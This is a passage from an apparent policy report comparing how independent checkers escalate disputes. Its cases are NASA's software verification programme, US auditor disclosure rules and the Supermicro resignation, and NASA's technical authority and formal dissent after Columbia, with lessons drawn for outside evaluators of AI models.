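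The General Accounting Office reported in 1991 that Intermetrics, the verification contractor, could appeal the board's decisions to NASA headquarters but had never done so, because it had agreed with all of them up to then. In 1993 the National Research Council warned that the contractor had no higher authority to appeal to. Both may have been right, because headquarters could hear an appeal, but Intermetrics did not report to headquarters' safety office and would have had to challenge the programme that paid it.

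Before each flight, the manager of each major component signed a certificate of flight readiness. The certificate stated either that the software met the mission's needs or that the manager had documented concerns about it. An error with a waiver was not enough to delay the flight. The verifiers' power had ended much earlier, once they reported the error and argued their case to the board.

Verifiers now have a better way to escalate a disputed finding. The director of the IV&V programme reports directly to NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance, according to NASA's *IV&V Organization*. The chief is one of NASA's technical authorities, whose agreement projects must seek on technical matters. A verifier who thinks a project has underrated an error can therefore take the matter to a superior whose budget the project doesn't control. Any power to hold up the project still belongs to that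 superior, not the verifier.

### Who pays and who chooses

In 2003 NASA began paying for IV&V from its general administrative budget, which implies that individual projects had previously paid at least part of the cost, as the Shuttle programme had. NASA could still overlook software that needed IV&V. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003) found that NASA had not effectively ensured that it assessed every applicable project's need for IV&V. NASA had not even provided a complete list of the projects.

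The programme now belongs to the headquarters safety office, while Goddard provides administrative support. Under a policy directive from NASA (2015), as later amended, the chief of safety directs and supervises the programme with guidance from an advisory board. NASA's 2021 budget text, as copied in Stratvocate's *Safety, Security, and Mission Services*, lists IV&V under the same funding heading as the agency's technical authorities.

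NASA requires IV&V for its highest category of projects and for second-category projects whose payloads have one of the two strictest risk ratings. The chief of safety can also select others. At the time of the Inspector General's 2014 review, the Office of the Chief Engineer collected lists of software from across NASA and identified the most critical projects, and the advisory board then recommended which of them to fund. The board included representatives of the divisions that ran the projects, so those divisions could influence the choice but no longer made it alone.

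The Inspector General found that NASA selected projects appropriately but could not afford to cover them all. NASA identified 17 projects for IV&V in 2014 and funded 13. The President's budget request would have covered only nine, but Congress added $7.8 million. The four projects left out, including the soil-moisture satellite SMAP, had to accept the risk or find other ways to reduce it. On the Inspector General's recommendation, NASA agreed to also require such projects to document the risk of going without IV&V.

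Part of the shortage came from the cost of the building in Fairmont. Of the $37.5 million the programme spent in 2013, $12.3 million went on facilities and administration. Under the original grant, the nonprofit affiliate of West Virginia University that owned the main building was supposed to pay its running costs. But in June 1993 a university official wrote to two West Virginia members of Congress, Senator Robert Byrd and Representative Alan Mollohan, asking for help in getting NASA to pay. NASA agreed the next month. The Inspector General could not determine whether either politician had intervened.

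NASA paid about $82.8 million for operations and maintenance over the next 20 years, and in 2010 it spent $993,000 replacing the roof of a building it did not own. The NASA Office of Inspector General estimated that cheaper accommodation could save up to $9.7 million between 2015 and 2018. Central funding protected the verifiers from project managers but did not ensure that all the money was spent on verification.

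### The case for letting projects pay

A verifier who works closely with a project can find problems while they are still cheap to fix. The US Air Force told the National Research Council that the further verifiers were from daily development work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. Shuttle developers and NASA staff agreed that close contact with the verifiers had helped them find or avoid errors beyond those in the formal reports. Even officials who wanted to drop IV&V were pleased with Intermetrics' other work, in which its engineers joined teams to solve specific technical problems.

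Project managers can also compare IV&V with other ways to make a mission safer, whereas a central safety office may know less about the alternatives. The Shuttle programme argued on these grounds for spending the money elsewhere. The argument was reasonable in principle, but the Council judged the alternatives NASA presented, such as a new compiler (a tool that translates source code into machine instructions), less important than IV&V. A project can also buy its own checks when headquarters runs out of money, as TDRS-K did.

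These are good reasons for verifiers to work closely with a project, but they can do so without the project paying them. For the Trident submarine programme, the US Navy had one laboratory write software and a separate one perform IV&V. The Council noted that the two teams typically still work closely together under such arrangements.

The Fairmont programme's own figures suggest that central funding did not delay its findings. In 2014, after about a decade of agency-level funding, NASA reported that the verifiers consistently found more than 90% of issues in the phase of development where they arose. It also reported that projects accepted more than 90% of the issues raised. On the mission that landed the Curiosity rover on Mars, the verifiers raised 952 issues over six and a half years, 21 of them at the highest severity. The figures come from a presentation promoting the programme, and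 verifiers may avoid raising issues that they expect a project to reject. Even so, the figures are evidence that verifiers can be useful without being on a project's payroll.

The best arrangement is probably for the agency to pay for verification and choose which projects receive it, while the verifiers work alongside the developers from the start. Its main weakness is that one budget decision at headquarters can reduce checks on every project at once.

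### The proposed cut of two-thirds

In 2025 President Trump's administration proposed cutting the IV&V facility's funding by 68%, from $43.3 million in the 2024 fiscal year to $13.8 million in 2026 (Beard, 2025, *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut*). West Virginia's members of Congress worked to prevent it.

Fernandez reported in *Trump considering cuts to NASA IV&V center in Fairmont* that NASA wanted to "significantly reduce and restructure" IV&V and the agency's separate Engineering and Safety Center as part of consolidating its technical authorities. Beard reported in *NASA responds to questions about budget cut for Fairmont IV&V facility* that when the local newspaper asked for details, the agency briefly explained the reason for the cut but not how it would affect the facility.

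Congress largely rejected the proposed cut to the wider budget account that contains IV&V. In NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025), the administration requested about $2.1 billion for the account, and Congress provided $3 billion. These totals do not show how much IV&V itself received. In March 2026 NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, visited the IV&V facility in Fairmont and praised its work, according to the Office of Senator Shelley Moore Capito's *Capito Visits NASA IV&V Facility with NASA Administrator* (2026). However, The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* shows that the administration again proposed cutting the wider account for 2027, by a third to just under $2 billion.

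## Financial auditors: audit committees and disclosed disagreements since 1971

A company listed on a US stock exchange must publish annual accounts and have an outside accounting firm audit them. The auditor examines the company's records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts present its finances fairly. The auditor can refuse to give a clean opinion, meaning one without reservations, but can't rewrite the accounts, dismiss the executives who prepared them or stop the company from doing business.

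Refusing a clean opinion is a little like refusing a required sign-off, because a company that can't file audited accounts may eventually lose its stock exchange listing. Unusually, though, the company can appeal by hiring a different auditor, which accountants call opinion shopping. The company also pays the audit fee, so an auditor who insists on a correction may lose a client that a more lenient auditor would have kept. NASA's Shuttle programme had similar power over its software verifiers, whose contract it funded and gradually shrank.

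### Disclosing why an auditor left

In 1971 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, began requiring companies to disclose disagreements with a departing auditor. The SEC wanted to discourage companies from switching auditors to get a more favorable opinion ("opinion shopping") by making the practice visible.

Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form on which companies announce important events, now requires a company to make a public filing within four business days if its auditor resigns, declines reappointment or is dismissed. Item 304 of Regulation S-K lists what the filing must contain. *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, warns that the deadline has no exceptions, even for a company about to publish its annual report.

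According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a company that changes auditors must disclose whether the auditor resigned, whether the audit committee or the board approved the change, and whether the auditor expressed reservations in its reports over the past two years. It must also disclose any disagreements. A disagreement is a dispute over accounting principles, the disclosures in the accounts or the scope of the audit that the auditor would have mentioned in the audit report if the company had not settled it to the auditor's satisfaction.

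GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) describes four "reportable events" that companies have also had to disclose since 1988. In the first three, the auditor has told the company that it lacks the internal controls needed for reliable accounts, that the auditor can no longer rely on what managers say, or that the audit needs a much wider scope. In the fourth, the auditor has information that casts doubt on the accounts, and nobody has resolved the issue to the auditor's satisfaction.

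Suppose a company wants to count a $10 million sale in this year's revenue, although the customer can still cancel. The auditor objects and the company gives in. If the auditor leaves the next year, the company must still disclose the disagreement. Suppose instead that the managers say the customer can't cancel, and the auditor thinks they are lying. Both sides agree on the accounting principle, so they may have no "disagreement", but the auditor's loss of trust is a reportable event.

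The company writes the filing, but it must ask the former auditor to state in a letter to the SEC whether the auditor agrees with the company's account and, if not, where it disagrees. The company must then publish the letter. AI developers could easily adopt this rule. Under it, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 would have come with a letter in which the UK institute stated whether the card described the institute's tests accurately.

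Other rules make it harder for a company to benefit from switching to a more agreeable auditor. Perkins Coie explains that the new auditor must ask the old one about disagreements with management before accepting the job. The company may also have to disclose to investors that it has since accounted for transactions similar to those in dispute in a way the former auditor would apparently have rejected, under a provision in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008).

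The SEC's staff may explain how a rule applies, but Perkins Coie considers them "highly unlikely to referee" a dispute between a company and its auditor. The greater weakness is that the company has to disclose the disagreement only when its auditor leaves, so it has nothing to report if the auditor gives in and stays.

### Section 10A and the one-day deadlines

In 1995 Congress created an escalation channel that an auditor must use while still working for the company. It added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act, the main law on trading in US shares. The text is in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, and the procedure has five steps:

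1. The auditor finds signs of an illegal act. It works out whether the act probably happened and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages.
2. The auditor tells management and makes sure that the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.
3. If the company doesn't deal with the problem, the auditor reports directly to the full board. This step applies only if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the executives and board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and their failure is likely to make the auditor resign or depart from its standard report.
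4. The company must notify the SEC within one business day of receiving that report, and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. It can resign as well, but resigning doesn't remove the duty to report.

If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by Tuesday. If the company doesn't, the SEC should have the report by Wednesday.

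The company gets the first chance to report itself, which gives its directors a reason to act before the auditor does. The law also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over the findings in a report to the SEC, and the SEC can fine an auditor who wilfully fails to send one. A similar rule for AI would have required METR to send a regulator its most serious conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI did not, even those that OpenAI had the right to keep out of the published assessment.

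An AI version of Section 10A would need a different trigger. Section 10A covers illegal acts, and a company can mislead investors with accounting that is aggressive but lawful. Releasing a model with a weak safeguard may also be lawful, so the rule would have to specify which findings are serious enough to report.

The SEC also keeps the reports confidential because it uses them in investigations. Investors may therefore learn nothing from a report unless the SEC takes action or the auditor leaves. As of April 2026, the U.S. Code still had the same conditions for going to the board and the same one-day deadline for the company.

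### Enron and the move to audit committees

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 it earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was hiding debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran, and Andersen kept giving it clean opinions.

Carl Bass advised partners at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, on difficult accounting questions, and he disputed some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. Enron admitted large errors in its past accounts that November and went bankrupt in December. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

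Enron did not dismiss Andersen until January 2002, so it had no change of auditor to disclose before the scandal. Bass's objections could not reach investors under Item 304, because the disagreement was inside the audit firm and the firm had sided with its client. AI evaluators could have the same problem if their own organisation depends on a developer for access and overrules them.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 301 made the audit committee directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, and for settling disagreements between the auditor and management over financial reporting. The committee consists of independent directors, who can't take consulting fees from the company or have other close ties to it. The company must provide the funding the committee decides the auditor needs, and pay for any lawyers and advisers the committee hires.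 Stock exchanges must refuse to list a company that breaks these rules and doesn't fix the problem when given the chance.

The Act also reduced other rewards for pleasing management. It banned auditors from selling audit clients many other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. A partner can lead a company's audit for only five years in a row. If a company hires a member of its audit team as chief executive or finance chief, the audit firm generally can't audit that company for the next year.

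Section 204 requires the auditor to report to the committee the company's critical accounting policies, any acceptable alternatives it has discussed with management, and which of these it prefers. The auditor must also give the committee other important written communications with management, such as a list of errors that management chose not to correct.

The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors, and its *AS 1301* (2012) sets more detailed rules for these communications. An auditor must tell the committee about any disagreement with management, resolved or not, that could be significant to the accounts. It must also report serious obstacles, such as long delays, unavailable staff, unreasonable restrictions or too little time to finish. If the auditor has a concern about an important issue and knows that management has consulted other accountants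 about it, the auditor must give the committee its own view. The auditor must do all of this before issuing its report.

The duty to report obstacles would be particularly useful for AI. Under a version of AS 1301, the UK institute would have had to tell a committee of OpenAI's board about the faulty copy of GPT-5.5 before finishing its report. The committee could then have asked for a working copy, although AS 1301 itself would not have required it to delay the launch.

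| Route | What triggers it | Who receives it | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS 1301 | Any significant disagreement or difficulty | Audit committee | Before the auditor's report | No |
| Section 10A | A material illegal act that the company has not dealt with | Full board, then the SEC | One business day for each notice to the SEC | No |
| Item 4.01 and Item 304 | A change of auditor | Investors and the SEC | Four business days | Yes |

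Auditors don't always follow these rules. PCAOB staff continue to find "a large number of deficiencies" in what auditors tell audit committees, according to PCAOB's *Audit Committee Communications*.

### Ernst & Young leaves Supermicro

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) builds servers for AI. In March 2023, Ernst & Young (EY) agreed to audit the company's accounts for the year ending June 2024. This was EY's first audit of Supermicro, and EY never finished it.

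In late July 2024, EY told Supermicro's audit committee that it had concerns about governance, transparency and the company's internal control over financial reporting. The board appointed a new director, Susie Giordano, as the only member of a special committee to investigate. The usual route through the audit committee was not enough because the investigation also had to consider whether that committee was independent, according to Super Micro Computer's *Form 10-Q*.

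In August, Hindenburg Research, an investment firm betting against Supermicro's shares, accused the company of accounting and export violations. Supermicro then delayed its annual report. EY had raised its concerns roughly a month earlier, so it was not simply reacting to Hindenburg.

Giordano's committee gave EY its interim findings on October 2. The findings did not reassure EY, which resigned on October 24. In its resignation letter, quoted in Saleem's *NVIDIA's Major Customer*, EY wrote that it could no longer rely on "management's and the Audit Committee's representations". EY was also unwilling to be associated with the accounts management had prepared.

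Supermicro filed its Form 8-K on October 30, the last day allowed. Its shares fell 33% that day, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*. The company disagreed with EY's decision to resign, partly because Giordano had not finished the investigation. Tech Monitor reported that the company also agreed to let EY fully answer the next auditor's questions.

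In its filing, the company described EY's loss of trust but stated that there had been no "disagreements" or "reportable events" apart from the matters it described. A researcher who counted only disputes over accounting principles could therefore miss this case, even though EY had quit because it no longer believed management. In its letter to the SEC, EY agreed with only parts of the filing, according to Longport. EY did not necessarily dispute the rest, since an auditor may be unable to tell whether some of a company's statements are true.

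The resignation left Supermicro without the audited accounts that Nasdaq, its stock exchange, required. Supermicro hired another firm, BDO, on November 18, and Nasdaq gave it until February 25, 2025 to file its late reports. The company met the deadline. By then the investigation had cost $18.6 million, Fortune (2025) reported. EY had no power to make Supermicro change anything, but its resignation put the company's listing at risk. By contrast, OpenAI could still release its next model if METR stopped working with it.

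### Was EY right?

Giordano's committee rejected EY's conclusions. According to Super Micro Computer's *Form 8-K* (2024), lawyers spent over 9,000 hours on the investigation and forensic accountants over 2,500. They interviewed 68 people and examined 52 sales, including two that EY had singled out. The committee did not disagree with how the company had recorded any of these sales and found no evidence of misconduct by management or the board. The company did not expect to correct its past accounts.

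These findings are a serious reason to think that EY overreacted. An auditor can face lawsuits if it approves false accounts, so it has a reason to leave when in doubt, even if leaving harms a company whose accounts are sound. But Supermicro's board chose the director who judged EY's complaints about the board's own committee.

The investigation also confirmed that Supermicro had rehired nine people who had resigned after an earlier investigation into its sales accounting, and had not always told the audit committee or the auditor promptly. In June 2024 it made a consulting agreement with its former finance chief, one of those who had resigned, without telling EY first. The committee found no bad faith but recommended a new finance chief, and the board adopted all its recommendations. In April 2026, 16 months later, the finance chief the board had agreed to replace was still in the job, according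 to *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest* (Gerut, 2026). A duty to respond would have helped little here, because the board had already accepted the committee's recommendations.

EY had also pointed to 11 export transactions. Giordano's committee saw no evidence that anyone at Supermicro had tried to evade export controls. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director, with helping to divert $2.5 billion in servers with Nvidia chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Liaw had left Supermicro in 2018 after the earlier investigation and returned in 2021. Prosecutors allege that the group put thousands of fake servers in a warehouse to deceive government inspectors.

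Liaw pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge the company, which *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) describes as an apparent victim of the scheme. The charges don't show that the accounts were wrong, and some of the alleged shipments may have come after the committee's review. Still, the charges make the committee's conclusion on exports look less reassuring than it did in 2024, and EY's general distrust look more reasonable.

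In April 2026, Supermicro's board started another investigation and again chose its own directors to judge the matter, although this time prosecutors were also investigating. The two leaders were Scott Angel, who had joined the board after EY left, and Tally Liu, the audit committee chair, who had been a director since 2019. The outside investigators report directly to both of them.

### Why auditors send so few reports to the SEC

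GAO found that the SEC received only 29 Section 10A reports between 1996, when the rule took effect, and May 2003. Six of them had arrived by mid-December 1999. By comparison, the SEC received about 2,800 filings on changes of auditor in the 2002 fiscal year alone, when Andersen's collapse forced its clients to find new auditors.

A Section 10A report was quite likely to have consequences. The SEC investigated all 29 reports, and by May 2003 it had taken action against eight of the companies, was still investigating ten, and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action. Some of those 11 companies had fixed the problem to the SEC's satisfaction, while others had gone out of business or had few assets.

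The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main US body, thought reports were rare mostly because companies respond when an auditor tells them about an illegal act. If so, the low number is a sign of success. Directors who know that the auditor's next step could lead to a report to the SEC have a strong reason to correct the accounts, and once they do, the auditor has nothing to report.

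But the number would also be low if auditors often gave in. Suppose that 100 companies each have a problem serious enough that the auditor should report it unless the company fixes it. If 95 companies fix it, three auditors stay silent and two report, the rule is working well. If only 40 fix it and 58 auditors stay silent, the rule is working badly, but GAO would still have counted two reports.

Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing how many auditors stayed silent. The SEC's enforcement cases give a minimum. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for allegedly failing to make a required report, or about one for every four reports it had received. Auditors settled six of the actions, accepting suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC in five and paying penalties in the other. The SEC can't have discovered every failure, so the true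 number was probably higher.

The reports also seem to have been a minor source of leads. The SEC's enforcement division handled about 600 cases in its most recent fiscal year, and nearly 140 of them (about 23%) involved accounting or auditing. Auditors and companies had sent only about seven Section 10A reports a year since the end of 1999. Many of the 140 cases may not have met the law's conditions for a report, and even careful auditors can miss a well-hidden fraud. Still, the gap is hard to explain if auditors were reporting most of the serious problems that companies failed to fix.

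Both explanations are probably partly right. Auditors probably settle many disputes in private, and the threat of a report presumably helps them. But an auditor who reported a client could expect to lose the client, while one who stayed silent faced a small chance of being among the seven the SEC pursued. The incentives favoured silence, at least before Sarbanes-Oxley gave auditors a committee of independent directors to complain to.

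Data on changes of auditor are equally hard to interpret. Between 2005 and 2024, an average of 11% of companies changed auditors each year, according to PCAOB's *Data Points*. Among companies that had to correct a major error in accounts they had already published, the rate was 29%. That higher rate may include both dismissals that were good for investors, because the auditor had missed the error, and dismissals that were bad for them, because the auditor had insisted on correcting it.

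Repeated opinion shopping seems uncommon. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor-Hopping Is Rare, but 13 Small Companies Defy the Trend* (2024) found only 13 public companies that had hired and fired auditors more than seven times in a decade, and all but one of them traded outside the major exchanges. However, a company may get the answer it wants by changing auditors only once, or just by threatening to.

Auditors also resign. In a GAO survey, about 22% of companies that had changed auditors gave the auditor's resignation or refusal to continue as a reason. The share was about 29% for small companies and 4% for large ones. The samples were small, and the margin of error for small companies ran from 18% to 41%, but the difference is too large to be explained by sampling error. Auditors may find small clients riskier or less profitable. They may also be reluctant to lose a large client's fees. If so, they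 are least likely to resign from the companies whose failure would hurt the most investors.

GAO collected its figures on Section 10A because John Dingell, a senior member of Congress, asked for them. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a confidential escalation channel is preventing misconduct or evaluators have stopped using it. A regulator that received confidential warnings about AI models could avoid this problem by publishing each year how many it received and what it did about them, without revealing their contents.

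## NASA's technical authority and formal dissent after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and punched through the heat protection on the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day and spent much of the 16-day flight trying to find out how bad the damage was.

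The accident led NASA to create two routes for engineers who disagree with a project, though neither gives an engineer a veto. Technical authority is a chain of engineering, safety and medical officials outside project management. Formal dissent is a procedure for taking a documented disagreement up the management chain, if necessary to the Administrator, who runs the agency.

### Three requests for pictures

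The launch films did not show the damage clearly, so the engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. They asked three times, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). On the second day of the flight, Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, in person. On the sixth day, a manager at the main shuttle contractor asked by phone, and Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, asked by email.

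The next day Hale phoned a Defense Department representative, who began looking for suitable equipment. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had the search stopped. Managers had focused on who was asking for the pictures and whether anyone had a "mandatory requirement" for them. Rocha had sent his request through his own engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers treated it as something engineers would like to have rather than something the flight needed.

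Without pictures, the engineers relied on Crater, a mathematical tool for estimating damage from small debris. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. Crater predicted damage deeper than the shuttle's protective tiles, but the engineers assumed that it overestimated the depth. They briefed the engineers who supported Mission Control for 40 minutes, but the mission management team spent only three minutes on the subject.

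The board concluded that managers had reversed the burden of proof by requiring engineers to prove that the wing was unsafe. Managers had also refused the engineers pictures that might have proved it.

The pictures could have saved the crew. NASA later found that the astronauts could have stayed in orbit until February 15, and that technicians could have prepared another shuttle, Atlantis, by February 10. A rescue would have required flawless preparation, and managers would have had to know about the damage before the seventh day of the flight. The two requests came on the sixth day, so there was almost no time to argue about them.

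### Safety staff who depended on the programme

Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike but mostly stayed silent. Mike Card, a safety manager at headquarters, talked to Bryan O'Connor, the head of NASA's safety office, about getting pictures of the shuttle in orbit. O'Connor deferred to the shuttle managers.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board put much of the blame on how NASA had organised its safety work. The Shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's centres, so the people who checked the programme depended on it for their pay. One official at Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at the same time, and was supposed to independently assess his own activities.

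The programme also controlled its own technical requirements and could waive them. It tracked 4,222 hazards in which a failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a NASA review.

NASA had received much the same criticism before the Columbia accident. The commission that investigated the Challenger accident had called for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounted that NASA created the office without giving it that authority, and that safety staff at the centres still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. The General Accounting Office criticised this arrangement in 1990, and a team chartered by NASA found in 1999 that safety staff were still not independent enough.

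### The Navy model

The board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that alone could waive the Shuttle's technical standards. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

The board based this on two US Navy programmes. Naval Reactors is responsible for nuclear propulsion, and SUBSAFE certifies that submarines are safe to dive. Both separate the people responsible for technical requirements from the managers responsible for budgets and deadlines. A submarine manager who wants to relax a SUBSAFE requirement needs approval from the technical authority and from the organisation that checks compliance. The director of Naval Reactors serves at least eight years. When nobody there objects to a proposal,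 management is expected to examine it critically itself.

The Navy had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets had a 2.9% failure rate, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Differences between the rockets and their customers could explain some of that gap, so the figures are weaker evidence for independent checking than they appear.

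In 2002, a task force had proposed a stronger system in which an independent safety organisation would hold one of three "keys" needed to certify a shuttle for flight. This would have amounted to a veto. The board did not think the arrangement was perfect, but it agreed that an independent body should be able to halt launch preparations. NASA's present system is weaker, because someone more senior can overrule almost any refusal.

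### The warrant holders

NASA called its first version of technical authority the Independent Technical Authority. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes "warrant holders", specialists who got their authority from the agency and were supposed to be independent of the projects' management and funding. According to SpaceRef, the task group that reviewed NASA's preparations for resuming shuttle flights thought the agency had met the intent of the accident investigation board's management recommendations, and it cited the new authority.

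NASA also asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study what could go wrong. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) had already built a computer model of the Shuttle programme in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*. In the model, success led to complacency, which led to cuts in safety work, and risk rose unnoticed for years. Adding an independent authority reduced the risk considerably, but the researchers had assumed that the authority would improve reporting and safety reviews and give safety officials more power. The result therefore shows how much an effective authority would help, but not whether NASA's would be effective.

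Their list of possible failures is more informative. It groups about 250 specific risks under four headings: the authority might approve something unsafe, block something safe, take too long, or make good decisions that have too little effect on the spacecraft.

NASA soon replaced the warrants with an arrangement closer to the one Goddard Space Flight Center already used. Goddard's engineering department lent engineers to projects, so each engineer had a boss outside the project. Centres that worked on the Shuttle were organised around programmes, which made it harder for engineers to pass on a concern that programme managers did not share.

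The change probably gave technical authorities better access to expertise. A warrant holder outside the normal management structure might have had the right to refuse a waiver but too few engineers to judge whether to, while a head of engineering can consult a whole department. The disadvantage is that the new chain runs through centre directors, who are also responsible for their centres' projects.

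### How the three chains work now

NASA's governance handbook (NASA, 2020; last amended December 2023) places the Administrator at the top of the technical authority chain. Engineering authority passes to the Associate Administrator, who is the agency's chief operating officer, and then to the chief engineer and the centre directors. At Goddard, it continues down through the heads of engineering to the lead systems engineer on each project. Safety authority follows a similar route through the chief of safety and mission assurance, who also oversees NASA's independent software verifiers. Medical authority passes from the Administrator to the chief health and medical officer.

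NASA pays its technical authorities from money that project managers do not control. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, from about 2007, a manager in the centre's engineering department, not the project manager, signs an engineering authority's performance appraisal. Projects still pay most of their engineers, who therefore cannot serve as technical authorities but can take concerns to one.

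A technical authority's power depends on who wrote the requirement in dispute. Suppose, for illustration, that NASA requires every pressure tank to withstand 1.5 times its expected load, and a project chooses, as a precaution, to build its tank to withstand twice the load. If the project later wants to lower that to 1.7 times, it can do so on its own authority, because it set the extra margin itself. The technical authority sits on the board that considers the change and can object, but the project's chair decides.

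To go down to 1.4, the project needs a waiver from the technical authority. A refusal is binding, so the project manager can accept it, withdraw the request, or appeal to the next level of management, which then decides.

The distinction matters for AI because a technical authority's refusal is binding only when a project wants to depart from a standard that someone else has set. If an outside rule had required evaluators to successfully retest any broken safeguard, OpenAI would have needed a waiver to launch GPT-5.5. If OpenAI had written the rule itself and could change it, the UK institute would have been like the engineer who objects to 1.7.

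NASA's safety chief has a stronger power for emergencies. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's*, from the same period, the chief could suspend any operation or project activity in an extreme case that posed an unacceptable risk to people, property or the mission.

### Formal dissent, applied to Columbia

Anyone on a NASA team can use formal dissent, including people with no technical authority. A team member who disagrees with a decision can still agree to support it or ask for a formal dissent. NASA reserves the procedure for important disagreements, not for cases where an engineer merely preferred another solution.

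Suppose Rocha could have used today's procedure on the sixth day of Columbia's flight. He would have told the mission managers, or an engineering authority, that he wanted his disagreement recorded and resolved. He and the managers would then have had to write down together the facts they agreed on, perhaps that a large piece of foam hit the left wing, that the films did not show the damage, and that Crater had never modelled anything so big.

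Each side would have added its position, its reasons and what it wanted done. NASA hoped that putting disputes in writing would make them less personal, and other programmes had found that it sometimes settled them before they went further. It would also have shown Ham and Rocha that they were partly talking about different requests.

The two sides would then have presented the dispute together to the next official up in programme management and the next one up in engineering. Officials one level higher would have received notice so that they could prepare to step in. In urgent cases, the parties can present the dispute orally and complete the paperwork later.

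If Rocha had still been dissatisfied, he could have appealed one level at a time until he reached the Administrator. Anyone who overruled a lower-level authority or rejected the dissent would have owed him an explanation. Rocha badly needed this duty to respond. Two days before he sent his email, he had asked whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing, and nobody had answered.

The procedure has an important gap, though. In its answers on technical authority, NASA advised projects to resolve a dissent before acting "whenever possible", but a project could proceed at its own risk while the dissent was still open if it told the next level first. Under this rule, the Columbia managers could have gone on without pictures while the appeal continued.

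The normal timetable would also have been much too slow for a spacecraft already in orbit. The *Ames Formal Dissent Process* (2021), used at NASA's Ames research centre in California, allows just under ten working days for each of four steps: deciding who should hear the dissent, hearing it, hearing an appeal, and a final review by the centre's director. A dissent could therefore take almost eight weeks to leave the centre, although Ames promises to move faster when necessary.

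### The 2018 review and the new name

In 2017 NASA began an internal review of whether technical authority still did what the Columbia board had intended. The review team first recommended narrowing the scope of formal technical authority. After comments from around the agency, senior leaders decided in April 2018 to keep both the scope and the separate funding, as recorded in NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018).

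They also told the chief financial officer to work out the minimum the authorities needed and to look for gaps. By September the medical authority was at risk of being underfunded, and NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018) called for a remedy by February 2019. Like the software verifiers, the medical authority could run short of money even though projects did not control its budget.

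The team wanted guidelines for deciding when an ordinary disagreement should become a formal dissent. The leaders chose instead to explain the existing procedure to staff and create a faster route where appropriate. It is a little worrying that, 15 years after Columbia, they thought employees still needed to be taught how to dissent.

The review led NASA to make several changes, which it set out in a memo to its centres (NASA, 2020). It dropped the procedure's old name, "dissenting opinion". The Associate Administrator, Stephen Jurczyk, thought "opinion" implied that a dissent could rest on something other than data. He and his colleagues also rejected a proposal to let each centre settle its own dissents, because employees would have lost their right to appeal to the Administrator. Instead, centre directors can now send an urgent dissent straight to a senior official at headquarters. Each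 centre must also keep a list of its dissents, showing the status of each and the level of management it has reached.

The emphasis on data is reasonable because it discourages people from obstructing a project over a vague feeling. But Columbia's engineers had too little data because managers had refused to collect it. If a procedure requires evidence, officials could reject the same engineers' objections for lack of data unless they accept missing evidence as a ground for dissent.

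### STS-121: two "no-go" positions and a launch

NASA resumed shuttle flights in July 2005, and the tank on the first flight shed another large piece of foam. It missed the shuttle, but NASA stopped flying for almost a year. Engineers removed the section of the tank's insulation that the piece had come from. They left in place the ice-frost ramps, smaller pieces of foam that keep ice from forming on the tank's brackets.

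In June 2006 NASA's leaders met to decide whether the next flight, STS-121, was ready. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and O'Connor, who was still in charge of safety, both recorded "no-go" positions. They wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to them and decided to fly.

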